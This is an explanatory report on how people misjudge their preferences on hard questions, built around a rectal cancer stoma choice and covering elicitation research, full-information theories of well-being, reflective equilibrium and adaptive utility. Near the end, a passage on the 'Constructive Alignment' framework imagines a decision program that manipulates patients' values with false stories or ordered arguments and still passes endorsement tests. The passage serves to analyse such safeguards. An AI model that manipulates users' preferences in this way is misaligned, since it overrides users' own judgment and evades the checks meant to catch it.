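# How people misjudge their own preferences on hard questions, and how learning and reflection change them

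## What it means not to know what you prefer

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. Governments, doctors and market researchers often need to know people's preferences, and they find out by asking or by watching what people choose. Psychologists call this elicitation, whether people respond with a choice, a price or a rating. It works well enough for familiar things, but when people are asked about unfamiliar ones, they give answers that change with the wording of the question, cannot explain them, and later take them back. Psychologists, economists and philosophers disagree about whether people in these cases have preferences that they cannot easily see or have none until someone asks. It is also unclear whether information, experience and careful thought bring people closer to knowing what they want.

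People have the most trouble knowing what they prefer on hard-to-evaluate questions, which are questions about outcomes that are unfamiliar, have several conflicting features, or give little feedback on whether an answer was right. Choosing a cancer treatment can involve all three.

### A stoma or a shorter life

A patient with rectal cancer might have to choose between two treatments. One leaves a permanent stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. The other avoids the stoma but comes with a shorter life expectancy. Real cases are less simple, because the position of the tumour often dictates the operation, and surgery that avoids a stoma can cause incontinence. But researchers have asked many patients about choices much like this one, and it illustrates three separate things that someone who "doesn't know" what they prefer may be missing.

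The patient may lack facts about the outcomes. Young, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Expectations of outcomes in patients with colorectal cancer*, reviewed 20 studies of what patients expected from treatment. Only one compared expected with actual survival. Its patients, who were receiving palliative chemotherapy (treatment that aims to slow or ease the disease, not cure it), expected a median of 44 months and lived a median of 30. A patient who is wrong about survival by more than a year can still state a firm preference, but it is based on a mistaken belief about the outcome. A doctor can, in principle, correct that belief.

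Survival figures don't show how this patient would find living with a stoma. In a small study of 35 people with temporary stomas, included in Young and colleagues' review, 55% found the experience better than they had expected and 30% found it about as expected. Presumably they already knew what a stoma was, but many of them misjudged how they would respond to having one.

Even with both kinds of knowledge, the patient may lack a settled trade-off between living longer and avoiding a stoma. A settled trade-off is the largest share of their life expectancy they would give up to avoid the stoma. Harrison and colleagues, whose results appear in *Debating Pros and Cons of Total Neoadjuvant Therapy in Rectal Cancer*, found that 63% of patients would give up part of their life expectancy to avoid a stoma, a mean of 34% of it.

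Patients may not have had such a number in mind before the interview. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of about 800 adults in family practices, respondents gave a median importance of 10 out of 10 both to living as long as possible and to being comfortable and suffering little. If they had seen these goals as competing, those who rated one higher should have rated the other lower, but the two ratings correlated only weakly. The researchers inferred that patients do not recognize the trade-off. That inference may be too strong, because a rating scale lets people give everything the top score, and even someone with a firm x* might do so. Still, a doctor could not choose a treatment from those ratings.

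### Why economists read preferences from choices

Economists long had a reason to pass over all this. Although preference was the basic concept in their account of behavior, they mostly inferred it from people's choices instead of asking about it, according to the symposium volume *Elicitation of Preferences*.

Inferring people's preferences from their choices is appealing because real acts presumably have weightier consequences than even the most intelligently conducted interview, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff observes in *Risk*, a guide for a committee of the US National Research Council. The practice also had a theory behind it. In *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review, the psychologist Paul Slovic lists the assumptions of the first formal theories of choice: decision makers have complete information about their options and the consequences, they are infinitely sensitive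 to differences between the options, and they can rank the options and choose to maximize some measure of value, which economists call utility. If all of this holds, a person who takes A when B was also available must rank A at least as high as B.

The theory also assumes procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking yield the same ranking. If the patient names a 20% loss of life expectancy as the point of indifference, the same patient must turn down the stoma-free treatment when it would reduce life expectancy by 30%. Slovic notes that when invariance fails, one cannot represent the person's preferences as the maximization of utility.

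These assumptions rule out a patient who does not know what to prefer, and they are hard to disprove with data. *The Experienced Utility of Expected Utility Approaches*, a 1980 report for the US Defense Department's research agency, describes maximization as a "meta-theory" in mainstream American economics. The theorist's job was to work out what people maximize, and an ingenious enough theorist can always find something.

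Fischhoff objects on more practical grounds that prices and choices reveal people's values only when they choose freely, optimally and with informed consent. Patients often don't choose under those conditions. *Preferences for treatment outcomes in rectal cancer* (Miles, Steele and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which about two-thirds of rectal cancer patients said they left the choice of operation to their surgeon. The operations those patients had are better evidence of their surgeons' judgment than of their own preferences.

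### Three umpires

If choices do not settle what people prefer, we have to ask what a preference is. In 1990 the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler illustrated the possible answers with a story about three baseball umpires, which Slovic quotes at the start of the review. The first umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them.

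The umpire who calls them as he sees them represents the view that values exist, as body temperature does, and that people perceive and report them as best they can, possibly with bias. On this view, the stoma patient has an x*, and the stated 34% may differ from it. The umpire who calls them as they are represents the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. If so, a patient who says 34% one week and 10% the next must have changed, misunderstood the question, or answered carelessly. The umpire for whom a pitch is nothing until he calls it represents the view that people often make their values while they answer. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, one formed on the spot from whatever considerations are at hand.

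Tversky and Thaler thought that the research best fitted the view that people construct their preferences. Slovic agrees, largely because of preference reversals, in which people rank two options one way when they choose and the other way when they set prices. The comparison with body temperature is limited because preferences have no equivalent of a thermometer, which measures a person's temperature whatever the person reports. A researcher with two conflicting answers therefore cannot simply check which one is wrong. Some philosophers would use as the standard what the person would prefer with full information and clear reasoning, but nobody can measure these idealized preferences either.

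### Values people can state and values they must work out

One account need not cover every preference. People may know directly which bread they like but have no ready view about wetlands. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, arrange goods by how much market experience people have with them. Groceries are at one end, followed by appliances, cars and homes. Clean air, wilderness and endangered species are at the other end, where the link between values and money is so weak that it may not exist.

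Fischhoff had described a more general range in a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation*. At one end, people have articulated values, meaning that they have already worked out an answer to the question and need only report it. At the other, they have only basic values, which are broad commitments such as staying alive or not being a burden, and must infer an answer to the specific question from them. Writers on medical decisions make a similar distinction. *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research* describes values as general and fairly stable, and preferences as rankings that people construct as they gain information.

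People can also make mistakes at steps other than inferring an answer from their basic values. Fischhoff (2005), in *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, divides an evaluation into four parts: specifying the question, understanding its terms, articulating a value for it from more general basic values, and expressing that value in a public form such as a number. Misunderstandings can look like unstable values. Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick, in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment*, point out that people add features to a sparse survey question to make it real enough to answer, and neglect features of a detailed one to make it manageable. A patient who pictures a leaking bag at a wedding and one who pictures a discreet bag under a shirt are evaluating different outcomes, so their answers could differ even if their values matched exactly.

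Fischhoff, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein described what happens when people are pressed for an answer and have only basic values to go on. In their 1980 chapter, republished as *Knowing What You Want* (1988), they call values on complex and unfamiliar issues labile, meaning easily shifted. Small changes in how a questioner poses the issue, phrases the question or collects the response can markedly change the answer. The questioner may confuse people, which adds random error, or hint at a correct response, which pushes everyone the same way. Asking for a precise judgment can also make an opinion look clearer and more extreme than it is.

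A 1979 experiment by the same three psychologists, which Gregory and colleagues describe, illustrates how people can have a firm sense of value and still give unstable answers. Participants judged how serious a death from a given cause is for society by saying how many times more or less serious it was than a standard loss, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. The two groups gave nearly identical multipliers. For a death from alcohol these were 0.91 and 0.89, and across 34 causes the two groups' multipliers had a correlation of 0.94. Taken literally, these answers put the value of an alcohol death at about $910,000 for the first group and about $8,900 for the second. Participants agreed on which deaths were worse but seem to have had no stable idea of what any of them was worth in dollars. Gregory and colleagues allow for other explanations. Participants may have treated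 the standard as an arbitrary unit and never considered its size.

Gregory and colleagues concluded that designers of valuation surveys should work as architects, who build a defensible value, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover one. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) give discovery a somewhat larger role. They hold that people must construct specific preferences but infer them from more basic values, and that the better people understand what shapes those inferences, the better their chance of learning what they want. If the stoma patient's answer has to follow from basic values, the patient can get it wrong even though no x* existed beforehand.

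### Two theses

Writers on this subject often fail to separate the problem from its remedy. What this report calls the access thesis holds that when a question is hard to evaluate, people have no immediate access to what they prefer, so their first answer is weak evidence of it. The remedy thesis holds that people come closer to what they prefer if they work through the decision step by step, learn the facts and arguments, and gain experience before they judge. Fischhoff's guide to risk controversies contains an early version of the remedy. For questions that an ordinary interview cannot make simple enough, it recommends talking with respondents about the issues, bringing them into group discussions, suggesting other perspectives, and giving them time to think.

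The access thesis would be undermined if people turned out to know their preferences, with first answers that held steady across equivalent questions and predicted later satisfaction about as well as considered answers do. It would also be weakened if the shifts came from the way people turn values into responses. *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, by Mellers, Weber and colleagues, defends a version of this idea. People in the study reversed their preferences for apartments between choosing and rating, but constant underlying utilities could account for the data if people changed strategies or weights from one task to the other. This is evidence against the view that people have no stable values behind their answers. It helps the stoma patient less, because the patient needs to know how much weight to give a stoma against years of life.

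The access thesis can also fail for the opposite reason, that the patient has not yet formed a preference and so can't be ignorant of it. This happens if the patient's basic values fit an x* of 0.1 and an x* of 0.4 equally well.

Other findings would count against the remedy. The same patient might reach a different, equally firm answer after hearing the same facts in a different order. Thinking hard might draw people's attention to whatever is easiest to put into words and leave them less satisfied with their choices. Or people might drift toward the opinion of whoever informs them. Agreement after reflection would not be enough to show that the remedy works, since a slanted leaflet also produces agreement.

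The two theses are independent. A patient may know the trade-off and still need to hear the survival figures. In that case, information helps even though the access thesis is false. Another patient may lack access and still lack it after any amount of discussion. *Measuring labile values*, an early report on the problem, allows for such patients. It says that even the greatest care may fail to resolve inconsistent values, and that people may at times have to admit that they do not know what they want, and act accordingly.

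### Learning a preference and changing one

Suppose a patient dreads a stoma, gets one, and a year later does not mind it. The patient may have found out what they already valued (preference learning) or come to value something different (preference change). A person's answer can also change only because of how the question is asked, as when an interviewer's tone suggests which reply is sensible.

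Miles and colleagues compared how people with and without a stoma value avoiding one. They asked 372 rectal cancer patients without a stoma, 269 patients with one and 204 people without cancer to choose between pairs of hypothetical treatments. The treatments varied in bowel function, in the chance that the cancer would come back and in whether they left a stoma. From these choices, the researchers estimated a weight for each feature. Among patients without a stoma, the weight was −1.290 for a stoma and −7.884 for recurrence, with risk on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio is 0.163, so these patients would accept a rise of about 16 percentage points in the risk of recurrence to avoid a stoma. That is just beyond the range of risks they were shown, so "a very large rise" is safer than the exact figure. People without cancer would accept about 14 points. Among patients who had a stoma, its weight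 was −0.034, statistically indistinguishable from zero. All three groups gave recurrence much the same weight, so their disagreement was about the stoma.

Bossema and colleagues, whom Miles and colleagues cite, found a similar gap when they asked about length of life. Patients with a permanent stoma after surgery would give up a median of 8% of their life expectancy to be in good health without it, compared with 37% for patients whose surgery had avoided one.

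These studies compare different people and did not follow any patient from one group into the other. People who mind a stoma less may be more willing to accept one, although that cannot explain cases where the tumour made a stoma unavoidable. Only about a third of the patients Miles and colleagues invited took part, and those coping badly may have declined. Even with a perfect before-and-after study, researchers would still have to determine whether patients had learned what they already preferred or their preferences had changed.

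Knowing what the patient expected helps to distinguish learning from a change in values. A patient who expected isolation but went out as often as before has learned that the prediction was false, and may have valued company just as much all along. If the patient now cares less about bodily privacy and more about time with grandchildren, their values have changed. *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* raises the possibility that a person's values change radically in drastic situations near the end of life.

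*Design of, and enrollment in, the palliative care communication research initiative* reports that seriously ill people move from treatments aimed at cure toward treatments aimed at comfort far more often than the reverse. We would expect this pattern equally if patients were learning what aggressive treatment is like or if illness were changing what most people care about in the same direction, so the direction of the shift does not distinguish between these explanations.

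Adaptation makes the distinction harder to draw. In *Surviving rectal cancer at the cost of a colostomy*, a survey in ten countries, more than 80% of patients in every country except Egypt rated their satisfaction with life with a colostomy (a stoma from the large bowel) as good or acceptable. A patient facing the operation can learn this in advance and count "I would probably get used to it" among the facts about the outcome. But a patient might fully believe this and still not want to become someone who no longer minds, and the contentment of people who already have a stoma does not show that this patient is mistaken.

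## Philosophical accounts of true preferences

A patient can be mistaken about what they prefer only if they have a true preference to be mistaken about. Since the nineteenth century, many philosophers have described this true preference as an idealized one, especially the preference the person would have with full information. Most of them were trying to explain well-being, meaning what is good for a person, rather than to interpret interviews or surveys. But their theories give "true preference" a definite meaning, and objections to the theories also apply to the idea.

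### The fully informed self

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) traces the theory to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. One option is better for a person than another if the person, fully acquainted with both and leaving morality aside, prefers it for its own sake. Henry Sidgwick then defined a person's good as what they would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. The emotional part matters for the stoma patient, who could know the survival rates without knowing how it would feel to live with the bag.

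In 1979, Richard Brandt turned the definition into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at the moments when they bear on a desire, and Brandt counts the desire as rational if it survives. Suppose a patient dreads a stoma because an uncle's bag leaked forty years ago. If the dread fades as the patient keeps picturing how modern bags work, it was not rational in Brandt's sense. Brandt excluded rewards, loaded language and the helper's prestige from the process, since any of these could change a desire by means other than the facts.

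Peter Railton's 1986 version treats the fully informed self as an adviser. As Shemmer (2011) states it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. Without the adviser, questioning a surgeon would not count as good for an uninformed patient, because a fully informed patient would have nothing left to ask. But the fully informed patient would want the uninformed one to ask.

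The theory is appealing partly because it explains ordinary mistakes. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. The theory also allows things to be good for people who do not yet want them, such as a fruit they have never tasted. Finally, it ties a person's good to what moves that person. Loeb (1995) criticizes the theory in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* but grants that this tie is attractive, since without it, it is hard to see why people would take an interest in their own good. The view still has defenders, including Fumagalli in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*.

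David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should appeal to the desires people would have under ideal conditions instead of the ones they actually have. He compared this to changing a watch's battery, which we do because the time does not depend on the watch and we want the watch to track it. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not matter. Idealizing desires likewise seems to make sense only if there is already a right answer about what is good for them to track, and the theory that desires make things good denies that there is one.

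Sobel replies that there are facts to track, but they are facts about the options. He imagines a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse the taster's palate between flavors and vary the order so that the taster responds to the flavor and not to leftover toothpaste. They can do this without any view about which flavor should win. Similarly, a desire based on a false picture of an option is in a sense not a desire for that option.

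This seems a good answer to Enoch, and it gives preference learning a clear meaning. People learn what the options are like, and their existing dispositions then determine what they prefer. But this answer assumes that an accurate picture of the options will produce a preference. The stoma patient may also lack a settled trade-off. Whether full information would supply one depends on whether the idea of a fully informed patient is coherent, and on whether there is only one possible fully informed version of that patient.

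### Can one mind know several lives?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had earlier called the approach unworkable. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The informed self's preference between two lives settles which is better for you only if that self knows accurately what living each would be like for you.
2. For some lives, nobody can get this knowledge without living them.
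3. An informed self that lives them one after another, and remembers, will not experience the later ones as you would.
4. An informed self that forgets each life before the next can experience each as you would, but its verdicts at different times may conflict, and nothing settles which of them counts.
5. So no informed self can compare all your possible lives in the way the theory needs.

First kisses illustrate the third premise. After many of them, nobody can find out what another would have been like for someone who had never kissed anyone. (There is now a separate literature on such transformative experiences.)

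Gwern's essay *Against utilitarianism* sets out the argument and the replies to it. Gwern rejects the first premise because it requires a judge who never errs. Gwern thinks this requirement would count against any moral theory, since one can always construct cases in which an agent following the theory would err. Stephen Campbell, in a 2006 thesis that Gwern discusses, has the informed self compare lives in pairs and accepts a rough ranking, like the one people give when they rank ice creams. Anton Tupa, in another 2006 thesis, holds that a judge can know what a life is like without taking up its viewpoint.

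How much Sobel's argument matters in practice depends largely on how different the lives are. People who have had a temporary stoma have lived both with and without one. Like Sobel's judge who remembers earlier lives, they compare the two from memory, and their life after the stoma is not quite the life of someone who never had one. It would still be odd to say that they cannot make the comparison. Sobel's argument is strongest against the theory as a definition of a person's good across every life they could lead, and much weaker against the advice to ask someone who has tried both.

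He also worries that full information would remove limitations that help shape our capacity to value things, a point Murphy (1999) quotes in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. Someone with unlimited time and knowledge might not care about a few extra years the way a patient does. Murphy suggests that a theory that requires less information might escape the criticism.

### Why listen to someone so different?

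Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with the common thought that we could evaluate our options if we had enough information about all of them at once. She raises two objections to building a theory on this thought. In the first, she grants that a fully informed version of you could exist but denies that it has authority over you. We can set out the steps of this objection using Norlin's (1995) review.

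1. Something is good for a person only if it connects with what that person cares about, at least when they are calm and have the information ordinarily available.
2. To understand every option fully, the informed self may need emotional capacities that the person lacks.
3. With those capacities, it may come to care about things that leave the person cold, and the person may not care what it wants.
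4. So what the informed self wants need not be good for the person.

Norlin gives the example of someone who freely tells friends about their faults. To understand how this affects them, the person's informed self has to feel their discomfort, and would presumably advise more tact. But a person without empathy may see no more reason to follow that advice than someone who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would enjoy it.

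Rosati's second objection is closer to Sobel's. Someone deciding whether to live attentively toward other people's feelings or deliberately ignore them is also deciding which sensibilities to have. To appreciate both lives from the inside, the informed self would have to change its sensibilities so readily that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows that the idea is vexing, but not that it is impossible. He also regards it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their informed selves wanted. Both objections depend on "full" information meaning everything there is to know. If it means everything the person is capable of knowing, the informed self is much more like the actual person. A related complaint is that the theory identifies people with their current motives and ignores the kind of person they would like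 to be. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies by counting those ideals among the motives.

Shemmer's amendment to Railton is perhaps more useful for actual decisions. My informed self cannot reasonably want me to want something that I have no rational way of coming to want, so its recommendations depend on what information it could reliably convey to me. A good doctor is in a similar position. Hearing "You wouldn't mind the stoma if you knew what I know" gives a patient little reason to agree until the patient learns some of what the doctor knows and can see why it matters.

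### The same arguments in a different order

Loeb objects that a full-information theory may not give a single answer. His argument can be reconstructed from two of his points in Gwern's summary, that learning enough would take lifetimes and that it would require minds unlike ours.

1. The theory makes your good depend on what you would want after taking in far more than any human being could.
2. To say what you would want then, we have to suppose that your mind works differently from a human mind.
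3. There are many ways to suppose this, and they may lead to different wants.
4. The theory gives no reason to pick one of them, so there may be no single thing that you would want.

Limiting the information to what science knows at the time does not help either, because a person's good would then depend implausibly on the date. Gwern answers that psychological laws describe only one of many kinds of mind that physics allows, so a fully informed mind is possible. That seems right, but it leaves open which of those possible minds has the preferences that count as yours. A better reply, from a reader's comment on Gwern's piece, is that a theory of well-being might leave some pairs of lives unranked and be no worse for it, just as a definition of baldness is no worse for leaving some cases undecided.

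How much it would leave undecided depends partly on how people respond to arguments, as an invented example shows. Suppose a patient would give up a share x of their life expectancy to avoid a stoma, and x starts at 0.25. The patient will hear two sound arguments. Argument A is that most people get used to a stoma, so avoiding one is worth little sacrifice, and its conclusion is x = 0.10. Argument B is that getting used to something does not make it acceptable, and its conclusion is x = 0.40. The patient adopts any conclusion within 0.20 of their current x and dismisses anything further away as unreasonable.

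If a patient hears argument A first, its conclusion is 0.15 away from the patient's view, so the patient accepts it and moves to 0.10. Argument B's conclusion is now 0.30 away, and the patient dismisses it. Another patient who hears B first moves to 0.40 and dismisses A. Both patients have heard both arguments and believe nothing false. Hearing the arguments again would not change either patient's view, and each would call the other's conclusion unreasonable.

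Other ways of responding give other results. Suppose the two arguments keep alternating and a patient always moves halfway toward the latest one. Wherever x starts, it ends up swinging between 0.20 and 0.30, depending on which argument came last. A patient who averages both conclusions with the original view stays at 0.25 in either order. So whether order matters depends on how the person responds to arguments, and more information does not remove the problem. Sobel's ice cream testers could cleanse their palates between flavors, but nobody can clear away the effect of an argument that has already changed how the next one sounds.

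Improving a person's preferences may have several possible results even if the order in which she hears arguments makes no difference. Consider someone who cares about wildlife, her ageing parents and her own health. With full information and perfectly consistent values, she might become a field biologist abroad, a lawyer who protects the marsh near her parents' house, or a campaigner who has given up everything else for the cause. Some of these versions of her would find the others baffling. Full information removes options that rested on mistakes, but it also adds options she had never considered, so she can end up with more options than before.

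She could try to break the tie by following the ideal self closest to who she is now, but this relies on her present values, and the reason for idealizing was that her present self is ill-informed and inconsistent. It is also unclear whether to measure closeness by the number of values kept or by their strength. Alternatively, the ideal selves could vote. A suitable voting rule might produce a winner, but she could not work out the result, and the selves on the winning side might have incompatible reasons for their votes, so it is unclear why the outcome would move her.

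A third proposal has her choose among her ideal selves as she would choose a trustee. She does what she would be told by the ideal self she would pick if she could survey them all. That self acts on its own understanding of her interests and need not follow her present wishes. She makes the choice as the ill-informed person whom idealization was meant to improve on, but every candidate has already passed the tests of information and consistency. The proposal describes something people do, for instance when they turn down a job because of who they would have to become to succeed in it. But it gives up the claim that her preference already existed for her to discover. If she picks the lawyer because the lawyer appeals to her, her choice partly creates the preference.

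### Who decides what counts as reflection?

All of this assumes we know which changes count as improvements. Suppose a week's retreat reliably makes people stop caring about bodily comfort, without telling them anything false. Should a patient have to attend the retreat to count as fully informed? People who attended will say it opened their eyes, while their families may say it brainwashed them. We can't settle this by asking which group has the right values, because under the theory, values are right when they come from the right process.

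The three obvious sources for the right process are facts about the world, the patient's present views about how to reflect, and the views the patient would have after reflecting properly. Each has a difficulty. The patient can learn from the facts what a stoma is like, but not how to resolve a conflict between two things they want for their own sake, or whether to decide in a calm mood or an intense one. The patient's present views about how to reflect may also conflict, and they may be wrong, as when a patient trusts only one charismatic healer. Using the views the patient would have after reflecting properly is circular, because we would already need to know which process is right. Requiring that people who complete the process approve of it does not solve the problem, since graduates of the retreat approve of the retreat. Checking each step with further reflection only postpones the question,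 because someone has to decide when to stop checking.

Treating an ideal self as the authority on what to want also seems oddly passive. If the patient became fully informed and asked what to do, then under the theory they should do whatever they would do if they were fully informed. But they already are and still have to decide, so at some point somebody has to choose without copying a better-informed version of themselves.

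People must therefore partly choose which processes to trust, and how far, because they can't assume that a hypothetical self has already settled every choice. They can still make mistakes, and some of these don't depend on any account of ideal selves. For example, a patient who wants to live longer is mistaken to pick the treatment that shortens life. Different ideal selves may also agree on a lot, and if nearly all of them reject an option, that is a strong reason to avoid it.

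The idea still has a more modest use despite these problems. People can improve their situation in small steps that they endorse at the time, choosing each new step from a slightly better position. The early steps are easy to agree on, such as sleeping before deciding, correcting the survival figures, and talking to someone who has a stoma. This seems a sound guide, and it does not require anyone to imagine a mind that knows everything. But it becomes less helpful once the obvious defects are gone, and even an early step can tilt the balance between conflicting wishes while seeming reasonable at the time, as each step did to the patient who heard argument A first.

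### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known description of such a process is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls developed for moral and political philosophy. In *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022) describe it as going back and forth between judgments about particular cases and general principles. When a judgment conflicts with a principle, the person considers what would follow from giving up each one, then keeps the adjustment that makes the whole set of commitments most plausible. Any commitment can be revised. Rawls thought that an equilibrium justifies its results only if it is *wide*, meaning that it takes into account all the relevant arguments and background theories. Otherwise, people might do little more than make their prejudices consistent with each other.

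The stoma patient might begin with a principle, "I would not trade away any of my life for comfort," and a judgment that conflicts with it, "I would refuse a treatment that gave me one more week in constant pain." The patient could change the judgment and accept the treatment, or weaken the principle and see what the weaker version implies about the stoma.

Rawls admitted into the process only what he called considered judgments, which a person makes calmly and with some confidence, while wanting to get the answer right and having nothing to gain or lose by it. A patient deciding about their own bowel can hardly meet the last condition. Rechnitzer and Schmidt would drop all these conditions even in ethics, because the conditions may exclude valuable evidence and because people can deal with doubtful judgments during the process itself. Dropping them seems clearly better for personal preferences,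 since a patient's fear may distort their judgment or may be the best clue to what they care about. Rechnitzer and Schmidt would keep the term "considered judgments" for the commitments that come out of the process, and others also use it for the answer a person reaches at the end of reflection.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath think the method of reflective equilibrium is too weak. Someone could sincerely and calmly judge that morality requires occasional random killing, adjust every other belief to fit, and end in equilibrium. By contrast, a scientist who began with baseless ideas about fruit flies would have to give them up if they used good methods. Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that the mere possibility of such a case does not discredit the method, and that the killing judgment is extremely unlikely to survive a process that includes all the person's other beliefs and other people's arguments.

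The reply is stronger against random killing than in the patient's case, because nearly everything people believe about morality counts against killing at random. By contrast, x = 0.10 and x = 0.40 may each fit quite well with a reasonable person's other commitments. The patient can use reflective equilibrium to rule out "no amount of comfort is worth a day of life", but that may not be enough to decide between the numbers that remain.

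### Joe in the cafeteria

Economists have a similar dispute. After experiments showed that framing and attention affect people's choices, many behavioral economists stopped treating choice as the measure of what makes people better off. They turned to "true" preferences, often defined as those a person would have acted on without the distortions. In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*, DesRoches examines this idea using the example of Joe, who can afford either cake or fruit for lunch and tends to take whichever the cafeteria displays prominently.

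Daniel Hausman supposes that Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges. On that description, Joe truly prefers fruit, and choosing the cake was a mistake. Infante and colleagues add that Joe also values small pleasures and some spontaneity, so each time he has to judge whether to resist the cake or enjoy it. He judges in favor of cake when he sees it in the cafeteria, and against it when he sees his waist in the mirror. To call fruit his true preference, we have to assume that he reasons correctly at the mirror and incorrectly in the cafeteria. Infante and colleagues object that this assumes a rational agent inside Joe who has already weighed everything, and whose conclusions are merely obstructed by Joe's psychology.

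That objection is a serious one. The mirror is also part of a context, and it directs Joe's attention just as the cake display does. If every influence on his attention were removed, it isn't clear that he would still have a preference.

DesRoches tries to avoid assuming an inner agent. He supposes that Joe has a value commitment to his health, meaning a stable attitude that he feels and believes he has good reason to hold. Joe chooses and follows an eating plan that fits this commitment. His choices under the plan express what DesRoches calls values-based preferences. If Joe abandons the plan when he sees cake, he has made an error by a standard he set himself.

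Philosophers call sticking to the plan "resolute choice." Joe could also protect himself from temptation, for example by drinking a liter of water before lunch to dull his cravings. He would still end up with the fruit, but he would arrive uncomfortable. If he is capable of resolve, he can get the same result without the discomfort.

DesRoches says that the account does not cover every choice. He treats the satisfaction of these preferences as evidence that Joe is better off, but does not claim that being better off consists in satisfying them. The account suits temptation, where people know what they value and fail to act on it. It helps less with hard-to-evaluate questions. The stoma patient may be committed both to living as long as possible and to bodily privacy, but even stable commitments do not determine how many months of life that privacy is worth. A similar gap remains for Joe if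 he is also committed to spontaneity, because he then has to decide how often his plan allows cake.

### Asking the later self

We could ask the person afterwards, instead of asking what an imaginary self would want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, formalize this as "reflective endorsement". They propose it for artificial intelligence systems that change what their users want, but the definition would apply to any adviser. Let τ be everything that happens up to some final time T, and let θ_T be the person's preferences at that time. D_refl(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied the person then is with the course of events, and is high if they would prefer some readily available change to it. The course of events counts as reflectively endorsed if D_refl is no greater than a chosen tolerance.

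The test handles some cases well. A patient who hated the first month with a stoma but is glad of the operation two years later would endorse it, and two years seems a better time to ask than one month. But suppose an insurer's decision program steers patients toward the cheaper operation by giving them false stories about the alternative and praising their choice, and they come to hold the values it promotes. At T they would change nothing, so D_refl is zero. The manipulation passes the test because it changed their values so thoroughly.

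Besides endorsement, Kanwal and Tran require epistemic integrity, which means that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences should not be expected to grow. This rules out the false stories. But the insurer could use a subtler program that tells patients only the truth and always presents argument A before argument B. Under the response rule from the earlier example, every patient would end at x = 0.10, believe nothing false and endorse the result.

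We need a third constraint, bounded influence, to catch this program. It limits how far a person's expected preferences may move from where they would have been under some baseline treatment. If the baseline presents the arguments in random order, half the patients end at 0.10 and half at 0.40, for an average of 0.25. The program has moved the average by 0.15, so it fails if the limit is smaller than that. But if the baseline is a doctor who also happens to begin with argument A, the program has no measured influence. And because the formula compares averages, a program that drove half its users to 0 and half to 0.50 would also score zero against the random-order baseline.

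The limit can penalize honest help just as much. Suppose patients left alone would stay at 0.25 because they wrongly believe stomas usually leak, and accurate information moves them to 0.10. The distance is again 0.15. Kanwal and Tran accept that preference change is often good, and they leave the choice of baseline open as a question partly about values. A stricter rule, which they take from work by Carroll and colleagues, allows only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences under consideration. Doing nothing always satisfies that rule, so in real cases it would often be the recommendation, even when a short conversation could correct a patient's fear of leaks.

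## Models of finding out what one values

If the stoma patient has a preference but does not know it, finding it is like estimating any other unknown quantity. The patient starts with a guess, gathers evidence and revises the guess. Statisticians have built a theory of choice on this idea, and they can use it to calculate the value of a conversation with a former patient. Another model, concerned more with reasoning than with evidence, describes the answer a person would reach by breaking a hard question into easier ones and thinking each through.

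### Adaptive utility

Standard decision theory lets people be unsure what an act will lead to, but assumes they know how much they would like each result. In the 1970s the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot dropped this assumption and called their theory adaptive utility. Houlding (2008) develops it in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, using the example of a shopper who has eaten many apples but never a banana. The shopper can look at the banana, smell it and ask friends about it, but has to buy it before tasting it.

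Houlding writes θ for the shopper's true preferences and u(r | θ) for the utility of a result r if θ is correct. The adaptive utility of r is the average of u(r | θ) over the possible values of θ, weighted by how likely the shopper thinks each one is. A friend's advice changes these probabilities and therefore the average. But θ stays the same, so the model describes preference learning, not preference change. Houlding thinks Cyert and DeGroot applied the model too broadly when they used it to explain fads, which more likely come from changes in what people actually like.

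Suppose the stoma patient rates outcomes from 0 to 100 and is sure that the treatment without a stoma is worth 50. Their best guess for life with a stoma is 40, with a standard deviation of 20, so they think there is about a two-thirds chance that the true figure lies between 20 and 60. Given these beliefs, the patient refuses the stoma. Then they hear from someone similar who has had a stoma for two years and rates life with it at 70. The patient treats this rating as a measurement of their own θ, with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 20.

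Bayes' rule weights each number by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. Here both precisions are 1/400, so the new estimate is

(40/400 + 70/400) ÷ (1/400 + 1/400) = 55.

The standard deviation falls to about 14. Since 55 is more than 50, the patient now chooses the stoma. In the model, the patient has only learned more about their preference, but an observer who saw only the two choices would think it had reversed.

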